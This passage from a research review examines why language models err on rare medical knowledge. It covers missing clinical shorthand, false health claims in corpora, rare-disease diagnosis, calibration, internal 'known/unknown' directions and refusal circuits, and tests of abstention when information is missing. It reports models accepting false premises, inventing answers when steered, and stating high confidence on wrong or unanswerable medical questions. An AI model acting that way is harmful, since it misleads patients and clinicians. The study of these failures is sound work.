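| HTN | hypertension | 285,064 | 100,600 |
| GBM | glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Clinicians routinely write "AVSS" to mean that a patient has no fever and stable vital signs. This meaning was missing from C4 and RedPajama, and every model in the study except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. The models with open corpora all failed on 18 of the 100 terms. Thirteen of these had fewer than 100 documents in Dolma, and the other five had between 256 and 2,740.

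Clinical abbreviations are the clearest medical case for the missing-data explanation. Their meanings are close to arbitrary, and although hospitals write them constantly, little of that writing reaches the web. Models lack examples of clinical notes rather than information about a particular disease, so adding articles about a condition would not teach a model what "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) means unless they were written the way doctors write notes.

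### Facts with several right answers

Shorthand is only a small part of medical knowledge. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) tested language models on ordinary biomedical facts, such as that insulin treats diabetes, drawn from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms and the links between them. For each fact, they counted the PubMed documents that mention both terms. Of the 28,375 facts, 81% had fewer than ten such documents.

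Accuracy fell as the number of documents fell. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was about 23% less accurate, in relative terms, on facts with fewer than ten documents than on facts with at least 1,000. For Llama 2, a general-purpose model from 2023, the drop was about 17%. Both declines are much shallower than BLOOM's on trivia.

Much of the decline may come from questions that have several right answers. The catalogue lists one treatment for type 1 diabetes but several conditions associated with hypertension, including heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. If the test accepts only "heart disease" and the model answers "stroke", a correct answer is marked wrong. Questions with several right answers made up 90.4% of the rarest group and a smaller share of the common groups. Frequency made almost no difference to accuracy on questions with one right answer. It did make a difference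 on the others, but the test can't fully distinguish a model that lacks the fact from one that gives a different correct answer.

Yi and colleagues also tested whether supplying a fact removes the problem. They used several methods of knowledge editing, which changes a model so that it gives a chosen answer. After editing with ROME, the most effective method, BioMedLM reproduced at least 98% of the inserted facts when prompted in the form used for the edit, whether the facts were rare or common. When the team repeated the original test, accuracy was much higher overall, but still about 16% lower for the rarest facts than for the most common. Missing text alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since the edits had inserted the facts in both groups.

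### False claims in the training text

More text about a condition improves a model's accuracy only if the text is correct. Jia and colleagues chose 12 disputed or debunked health claims, such as "vaccines cause autism," and estimated how many documents in each corpus supported or opposed them. They then asked four general-purpose models a direct question ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and a leading question ("How does X cause Y?") about each claim.

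| Response | Direct question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the claim | 85% | 54% |
| Neutral | 4% | 13% |
| Supported the claim | 10% | 31% |

Four models (Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct) answered questions about 12 claims, which gave only 48 answers to each kind of question, so support rose from about five answers to about 15. The medically adapted models in the study showed a similar pattern. Newer models may well behave differently.

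The change in wording matters more than the exact percentages. All four models correctly answered that there was no reliable evidence for treating cancer with chelation therapy, which removes metals from the blood. When asked how chelation treats cancer, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use it for that purpose, and two other models implied that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. These three models had the right answer available and still accepted the false premise. For an error of this kind, more text about the condition would repeat what the model had already learned.

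The contents of the corpus may have affected the models' answers on some claims. Among documents in Dolma that took a side, 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis and 61% supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer. None of the three models with open corpora denied either claim. For vaccines and autism, only 31% of the documents that took a side supported the claim, but they numbered about 46,000, against roughly 330 for magnet therapy. Jia and colleagues argue that the share of supporting documents matters more than their number. The correlations support this only weakly, at 0.28 for the share and −0.20 for the count, across just 12 claims.

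Most documents supporting the false claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from research papers. A developer could filter out some of these sources, but commercial and personal pages also contained some of the shorthand with its correct meaning. Patient forums, for example, supplied 56% of the sampled documents in which "BM" meant "breast milk".

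### Outdated advice and other languages

Some wrong statements in a corpus were correct when they were written. After a guideline changes, pages with the old advice stay online and may outnumber pages with the new advice for years. A large amount of text about a condition could then make the outdated answer more likely. Other facts are missing from a corpus because they are newer than it. C4, for example, predates COVID-19 and contains nothing about it. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes models that give outdated information or miss recent changes when a fact is newer than their training data. None of the counting studies compared old and new versions of a guideline, so it is still unclear how much of the problem in medicine comes from the balance between them.

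Comparing languages tests more directly whether knowledge depends on the amount of text. Training corpora are mostly English, so if a model needed many documents in the patient's own language, its accuracy should fall sharply outside English. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested this with 4,917 patient cases, covering 360 genetic diseases, in ten European and non-European languages. Performance was consistent across the ten. The cases came from structured lists of findings, so each version carried the same information. Models seem able, at least for these languages, to use in one language what they learned in another.

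That result may not hold for every language. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did much worse in African languages with little online text, such as Amharic and Sepedi. They also describe models doing worse when people write Indian languages in Roman letters instead of native script, as many do in text messages. Performance dropped even when the models appeared to have understood the message, which suggests that translation was not the only problem.

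### Accuracy on rare diseases

If missing data explains the errors, models should do worst on the rarest diseases. Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026), using 2,000 real patient cases grouped by how common each patient's disease is. Each model was given a list of the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and returned up to five possible diagnoses with a stated confidence for each. The ultra-rare group, with 939 cases, covered diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The less rare group covered diseases that affect at least one in 100,000.

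This table gives the share of cases in which the right diagnosis came first:

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Llama's 4.6% was the best ultra-rare score among eight small open models, the kind a hospital could run on its own computers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right in 18.2% of cases for diseases affecting one to nine people per million, and in 0.4% of cases for rarer diseases. The DeepSeek models are far larger and date from 2026, but the study included no closed commercial models. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro less than it appears to in the table, because with reasoning on, the model returned no usable answer for 90 of the harder ultra-rare cases. On cases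 it answered in both modes, the gain was 1.9 percentage points.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was no more accurate than the best small models on less rare diseases, but more than three times as accurate on ultra-rare ones. An average over all cases would hide most of that difference. The larger LLaMA models similarly improved on the rarer shorthand.

Stated confidence remained far too high on ultra-rare diseases. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the expected calibration error rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. Its accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points between the two groups, so its average confidence can have fallen only a little. Within the ultra-rare group, its confidence was still a good guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of about 0.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance.

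### Why good confidence cannot rescue a weak model

Even with good separation, a model that is right too rarely cannot be used safely by accepting only its most confident diagnoses and sending every other case to a specialist. Jiang and colleagues show this with a counting argument.

Suppose there are $N$ patients and the model's first diagnosis is right for a share $p$ of them. It therefore has $pN$ right answers. The hospital accepts its diagnosis for a share $c$ of the patients, which is $cN$ cases. At best, every right answer falls within the accepted cases, so the accuracy among them, called selective accuracy, cannot exceed

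$$\frac{pN}{cN} = \frac{p}{c}$$

or 100%, if $p/c$ is larger than 1.

For Llama-3.1-8B, $p$ was 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases, so it would diagnose 46 of 1,000 such patients correctly. If the hospital accepted the 100 most confident diagnoses, at most 46 could be right, so selective accuracy could not exceed 46%. Recalibrating the model would not raise this limit, because it changes only the confidence attached to each answer. A model must be right on at least 5% of all cases to reach 50% accuracy on a tenth of them, and none of the eight small models was.

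The small models also fell well short of their ceilings. Qwen2.5-14B had a ceiling of 42% at 10% coverage, but when cases were selected by its own confidence values, 16% were included and it was right in 18% of those. Llama gave so many answers the same confidence that its cut-off included 92% of the cases, and it was right in 5% of those.

The ceiling rises to 84% if the hospital wants a list to investigate instead of a single diagnosis, because Llama included the right disease among its five suggestions in 8.4% of ultra-rare cases. To reach that ceiling, Llama would still have to be most confident in almost exactly the cases where its list included the right disease.

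For the DeepSeek models, $p/c$ is above 1 at 10% coverage, so the formula allows accuracy of up to 100%. Their actual accuracy was reasonably good, at roughly 69% to 79% on the tenth of ultra-rare cases where they were most confident, if ties in confidence are broken in their favour. The larger models therefore gave more right answers, and their confidence could be used to find some of them.

### Rare diseases and rare text

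These results are weaker evidence for missing data than they appear, because Jiang and colleagues sorted diseases by how many people have them, not by how much has been written about them. Some rare diseases are widely written about. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disease that causes tumours along the nerves, appears in many textbooks. It alone supplied about 35% of the less rare cases in the collection of 10,374 records from which Jiang and colleagues drew their sample.

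When each disease counts equally, instead of each patient, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stays between 1.3% and 4.9%. The ratio between the two accuracies falls from roughly 9–25 to 2–6. So a few well-known diseases produced much of the gap between the groups.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to hold constant the amount written about each disease. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the number of patients with each disease in the full collection as a stand-in for its coverage in published reports. When they compared less rare and ultra-rare diseases with similar numbers of patients, 95% of the gap remained. When they used a second method, which paired individual diseases, the gap was slightly larger than the original.

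This is limited evidence against the missing-data explanation. The models did worse on ultra-rare diseases even when the amount of writing seemed equal, but there were only 13 pairs, and the number of patients in one collection is an indirect measure of training text. A disease with ten patients in the collection might have thousands of other pages about it, or almost none. Jiang and colleagues say that these comparisons limit how much exposure could explain but do not isolate an effect of prevalence.

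Chen and colleagues found a conflicting result with their 2026 benchmark, RareArena. Accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but it did fall as PubMed mentions of them decreased. That pattern favours the missing-data explanation. However, the benchmark's cases came from published reports, so every disease in it had been written about at least once, and models may have trained on the reports themselves.

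The choice of benchmark can affect measured accuracy as much as the rarity of the diseases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) combined the results of 15 studies. Models put the right diagnosis first in 21.7% of cases on the benchmark with the most ultra-rare diseases and in 52.0% on another with fewer. But on two benchmarks where about 30% of the diseases were ultra-rare, accuracy was 16–20% and 32–46%. One contained a single published case for each disease, while parts of the other had many patients with the same disease. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result at high risk of bias, usually because the test cases might have been in the models' training data.

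Rare diseases could also just be hard to diagnose from a list of findings, though older software suggests that it is possible. Jiang and colleagues built a simple program that compares a patient's findings with expert lists of each disease's features, and it put the right disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases. However, the same curator had often written both the patient record and the disease list. A stricter correction for this overlap reduced the program's score to 5.2%, while a test on patients from three independent sources gave 23.0%. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about established diagnostic software, using 5,213 published case reports.

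In *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the typical features and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. The models' feature lists matched expert ones poorly, with a typical overlap below 0.10 for every model on a scale from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical lists). The models did better with genes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically named 64% of those in the expert databases.

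Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how common a disease is and how well the models' lists matched. They measured the number of patients, not the number of web pages, so their conclusion that models do more than mirror how often something appears on the web goes too far. Scores were also so low for all diseases that they could hardly drop further on the rarest ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model has learned less about a disease because few people have it.

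Groza and colleagues then gave the models' lists describing the diseases to LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient's findings. With the lists from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LIRICAL found the right disease about as often as it did with the expert lists from Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. But when the researchers asked the models to diagnose the same patients directly, the models rarely included the right disease in their top ten suggestions for more than 10% of cases.

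## What happens inside a model when it half-knows a subject

Groza and colleagues found that a model can contain useful information about a disease and fail to use it. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that a model can also process a name as familiar, and answer, when it cannot produce the fact in question. Most of these studies used athletes, cities, songs and films, so applying their findings to diseases is an inference with little direct evidence behind it.

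### Reading and changing a model's activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. The lists are hard to read directly, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large catalogue. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the original list accurately and for using few patterns at a time, which is what "sparse" refers to. In symbols,

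$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a pattern (usually called a direction), and $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is active. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given token.

Researchers work out what a direction stands for by reading the texts that activate it, so the label is their interpretation. To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, they can add more of it while the model is running:

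$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

This is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If adding the direction changes the answers as expected, and adding a random direction doesn't change them, the first direction probably helps produce the behaviour.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on facts about 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

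Some directions in the models' middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same directions worked for all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the known direction and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown one. The signal was less reliable on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown direction was active on 53% to 76% of these titles, depending on the model, and the known direction on 6% to 22%.

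The steering experiments used the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown direction to Gemma 2 2B, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce that direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

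Adding the known direction had much less effect. Refusals fell slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B, although in one example the steered Gemma model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity can make a model refuse, but weaker evidence that a signal of familiarity can make it invent an answer. The steering was also very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activations.

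The same directions affect how the model looks up facts. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts about a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads take less information from unknown names than from known ones, and adding the unknown direction made them take less from known names too.

Without steering, the unknown signal often failed to stop the model from answering. When asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no correct information about, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin. With moderate steering towards the unknown direction, it replied that it had no access to such details.

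### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Using a method related to sparse autoencoders, they built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features influenced which. They then checked the result by changing those features in the real model.

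Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it had no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Any question to the assistant activates these features, so the model refuses by default. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal, and the model answered basketball. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

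The case closest to half-knowledge came when the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity with Karpathy therefore seems to have switched off a refusal that would have been right for a question about his papers.

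A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. In the smallest model, the internal signal of familiarity was already as strong as the test could measure. Yet that model gave fully correct answers about none of 42 well-known athletes, and the three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, the four scores were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

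The account of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably incomplete. If it were complete, activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, but it didn't. Most of the successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published cases where it worked.

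### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer about a familiar subject has at least two possible causes, which an accuracy score cannot distinguish. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it from its own weights for that question.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checking whether it could supply the fact. They tested recall by asking four short questions about the fact without the passage. A model had to answer all four correctly in most of its attempts.

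GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first and 11% to 12% with reasoning. Small models had stored much less. Gemma 3 27B had stored 77% of the facts, and Gemma 3 1B had stored 15%.

Rare facts were mostly stored but harder to recall, which suggests another explanation for the link Kandpal and colleagues found between the number of relevant training documents and accuracy. The table compares how Gemini 3 Pro, answering without reasoning, handled facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

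| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

These figures probably overstate recall failure, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two storage tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. Popular and rare facts were held to the same standards, though, so this unevenness doesn't readily explain the difference between them. A more serious limit for medicine is that even an obscure Wikipedia page is fairly prominent text, whereas the shorthand Jia and colleagues studied was often almost absent from the training corpora.

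Reasoning before answering helped most where recall was weakest. In models built to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. This gap suggests that reasoning does more than give the models extra chances to guess, which should have helped with both kinds of fact similarly.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when a question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). Models had no such difficulty with reversed questions when they could pick the answer from a list. Medical reference works usually start with a disease and list its symptoms, whereas a patient starts with the symptoms. If the same effect holds in medicine, it could partly explain why the models Groza and colleagues tested described rare diseases better than they diagnosed them,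 although diagnosis also requires weighing many findings together.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found further signs of recall failure in 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked each model general-knowledge questions, supplied only the first token of the correct answer, and let the model continue. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers longer than one token. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy.

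Supplying the first token also gives the model a hint, so it might complete an answer that it could never have recalled. To test this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had rated about equally likely. Models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer. Supplying the first token does not fix the errors, because someone must already know the answer. Having a model try different opening characters itself helped little, because it still rated its own wrong start higher.

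### An illustration with a rare disease

This example is hypothetical, and no experiment has tested whether the mechanisms above combine in this way. A mother writes that her son has DOK7 congenital myasthenic syndrome and asks which medicine doctors normally use. The name of this very rare inherited disease resembles myasthenia gravis, but pyridostigmine, the standard medicine for myasthenia gravis, often makes DOK7 syndrome worse. Doctors usually prescribe salbutamol or ephedrine instead.

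If the model processes the name as unfamiliar, its default refusal stays on and she gets a reply that it has no reliable information. But the word "myasthenic" appears often in text about the better-known disease, and that familiarity might be enough to switch off the refusal. The model would then have to name a drug. It would recommend pyridostigmine in an ordinary, fluent answer, because that drug is the one most closely associated with the words in her question. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly credited Karpathy with a famous paper from his field.

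A model that had stored the fact about salbutamol could still give her the same wrong answer. A researcher could check whether a model has stored it by giving the model the opening of a review article on the disease, cut off just before the drug's name. If the model completes the sentence correctly, it doesn't need more text about the disease, and reasoning before it answers might be enough to correct its answer. If it can't, the fact has to come from elsewhere, such as a fetched document or further training.

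Resemblance to a famous name may not be enough to cause this error. In Gemma 2 2B, the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" both activated the unknown direction. Disease names may behave differently because their parts carry meaning. "Myasthenic" correctly indicates that the boy has weak muscles, which could make the name seem more familiar than the model's knowledge of his treatment justifies.

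### What researchers have tested in medicine

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how models represent and process medical knowledge. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a medical case, but the case doesn't test the default refusal. The model was asked which other symptom to check for in a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, headache and raised liver enzymes. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy complication.

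Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt never mentioned it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented. So the model's original answer depended on the unstated diagnosis of preeclampsia. But the model got this textbook case right, so the case provides little evidence about how it handles a disease it half-knows.

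*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified small sets of neurons, less than 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions in six open models. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the same neurons correctly classified 66% to 75.5% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 53% to 67% for randomly chosen neurons. This suggests that trivia errors and biomedical errors have something in common inside a model. On questions about invented things, including a made-up medicine, the neurons did very well in some models but worse than random ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

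Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a version adapted for medicine. They selected neurons separately for each set of questions. On BioASQ, the neurons separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.974 in the general model and 0.955 in the medical one. But they kept only questions that a model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. Ferrando and colleagues had likewise discarded names that fell between known and unknown. Neither result shows how clear the signal is when a model is right only some of the time, as it would be with half-known diseases.

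The neurons also seem more useful for detecting likely errors than for preventing them. When Cavus and colleagues silenced them, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on trivia in Gemma and by 0.9 points on BioASQ in MedGemma. Most of the neurons they selected in Gemma were closely correlated with others they had not selected, so the signal is probably spread beyond the small number they selected.

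In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medically adapted model, answer questions about drug classes. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the drug class, and copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the answer. The middle tokens of the class name had the strongest effect, whereas earlier work on general facts had pointed to the last token. Ferrando and colleagues looked for their directions only at the last token of each name, so a similar search using diseases or drugs may need to cover the whole name.

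## Whether confidence falls when knowledge or information is missing

Models have an internal signal of unfamiliarity, but Ferrando and colleagues found that it often fails to stop them from answering. Patients cannot see this signal, only the wording of the answer and, if they ask for it, a percentage for the model's confidence. Researchers test whether the wording or the percentage changes when it should by removing knowledge or information.

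Studies of this question usually remove information, such as part of the patient's story, because removing a fact from a trained model is much harder. Their results therefore apply more to incomplete questions than to diseases a model never learned. The closest evidence on missing knowledge is still Jiang and colleagues' work on ultra-rare diseases, where accuracy collapsed and stated confidence stayed far too high.

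### Taking away the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked them to answer each one and state their confidence. They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. The study appeared in August 2026, and the newest model it tested was GPT-5.

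Their main measure, the *unsafe confident error rate*, is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with a stated confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$, here 80%:

$$\mathrm{UCER}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i \ \text{and}\ c_i \ge \tau\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $c_i$ is the stated confidence. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

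| Model | Accuracy, all options present | Stated confidence | Unsafe confident errors | Chose "insufficient", right option removed | Stated confidence | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
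| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence hardly responds to the loss. That fits the two small open models, whose stated confidence went up, but it fits GPT-5 less well, because its confidence fell by about 12 percentage points. The LLaMA-3 figures also need caution, since the paper elsewhere puts that model's rate of wrong choices at 79.8%, lower than its rate of *confident* wrong choices.

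Unsafe confident errors rise when the correct option is removed mainly because there are many more errors overall, since every answer except "insufficient information" is now wrong. Among GPT-4o's wrong answers, the share with at least 80% confidence fell from 83% to 69%. For GPT-5, it barely changed, from 20% to 23%. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o, but a clinician who ignored every answer below 80% confidence would see far fewer errors from GPT-5.

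The label on the replacement option may also have lowered abstention. Each case still included all its facts, so a model that detected that the answer was missing would have needed an option such as "none of these", which the test did not offer.

In a separate experiment, the team kept the correct option and added warnings. The strongest warning stated that the information might be insufficient and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%, which the paper counts as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But no information was missing, so a model that recognized this had no reason to become less confident. The warning did reduce unsafe confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

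### Deleting part of the patient's message

A more realistic test deletes part of what the patient wrote. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (July 2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, and cut the second half of the user's last message. Suppose the woman with myasthenia asks for an antibiotic, but the deleted half of her message named her disease. A safe reply would ask about other conditions before naming a drug, while a reply that confidently names a drug counts as over-commitment.

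Four models answered, and the same four then judged all the replies. GPT-5.5 over-committed in 14% of conversations by its own judgement and 30% by that of the other three models, so the table uses only judgements by models from other companies. The table also includes two tests on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. In the first, Afrasyab replaced the right option with a statement that none of the other options was correct. In the second, he removed the description of the patient and added an option for insufficient information.

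| Model | Over-committed in conversation | Picked a wrong option, right one removed | Picked an option, case removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 15% |

The models got 92% to 96% of the unaltered exam questions right, so they had most of the knowledge the exam tests. How well a model handled missing information depended on the task. Opus 4.8 was the safest in conversation and the worst at noticing a missing option, while the reverse was true of Gemini. Most differences between models on 100 questions could be due to chance, but Opus also failed to notice a missing option more often than Gemini when Afrasyab repeated the exam tests with 300 questions. An exam result is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot will ask a patient a question it should ask.

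The messages were cut crudely, and of the 33 shortened ones that Afrasyab, a physician, examined, 24 ended mid-word and 14 could still be answered. On the cases he judged to be clinical and truly incomplete, Opus still over-committed least and Gemini most. Removing the case worked even less well on a second exam set with short questions. Many of those questions made sense without the case, so the models picked an ordinary option 86% to 92% of the time.

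### Whether newer models abstain more

Defenders of newer models argue that these models have become better at identifying questions they can't answer. MetaMedQA, a test that Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, can be used to compare older and newer models. It has 1,373 exam-style questions, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "None of the above" is correct for 115 of them. Another 162 can't be answered, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist and some that refer to a missing image.

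The original study found that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt warned that some questions might have no answer, it did so for 44.4% to 51.8%. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 26 and 27 September 2026.

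| Model | Overall accuracy | Chose "None of the above" when right | Chose "I don't know" when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (May 2026) | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September 2026) | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-5.5 did far better than the small GPT-4.1 nano when both had the same instructions, which supports the view that stronger models abstain more. GPT-6 Sol did much worse than GPT-5.5, probably in large part because its instructions were different. The May study also asked each model whether it needed more information, which may have suggested that some items had no answer. Even GPT-4.1 nano, which got little more than half of the test right, chose "I don't know" seven times as often as GPT-4o had without a warning. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's result may be the better guide to ordinary use, because they gave GPT-6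 Sol no hint and a patient who leaves out something important gives none either.

GPT-6 Sol's confidence did not fall enough on the unanswerable questions. These made up 12% of the test but accounted for 148 of the model's 237 errors. The model stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of those 237 errors. Only 89 errors came from the rest of the test, so the model must have answered at least 91 unanswerable questions wrongly with that level of confidence. Some of those answers may have been "None of the above", which is reasonable when a question asks about an organ that doesn't exist. On questions with an ordinary right answer, GPT-6 Sol was right 94.6% of the time.

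GPT-6 Sol also had trouble recognising weak evidence. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave it 500 research abstracts without their conclusions and asked whether each supported an answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe". Experts had marked 55 as "maybe", and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 14 of them.

### Percentages, repeated answers and wording

These tests measure doubt in different ways, which affects their results. The easiest measure to collect is a stated percentage. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar (2025) asked 12 models 655 exam questions in three wordings each, for a total of 1,965. The models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o did somewhat better, averaging 64.4% and 59.0%, but a five-point gap is too small for a doctor to act on. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.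 These models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-6 Sol's percentages separate right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.80 on MetaMedQA.

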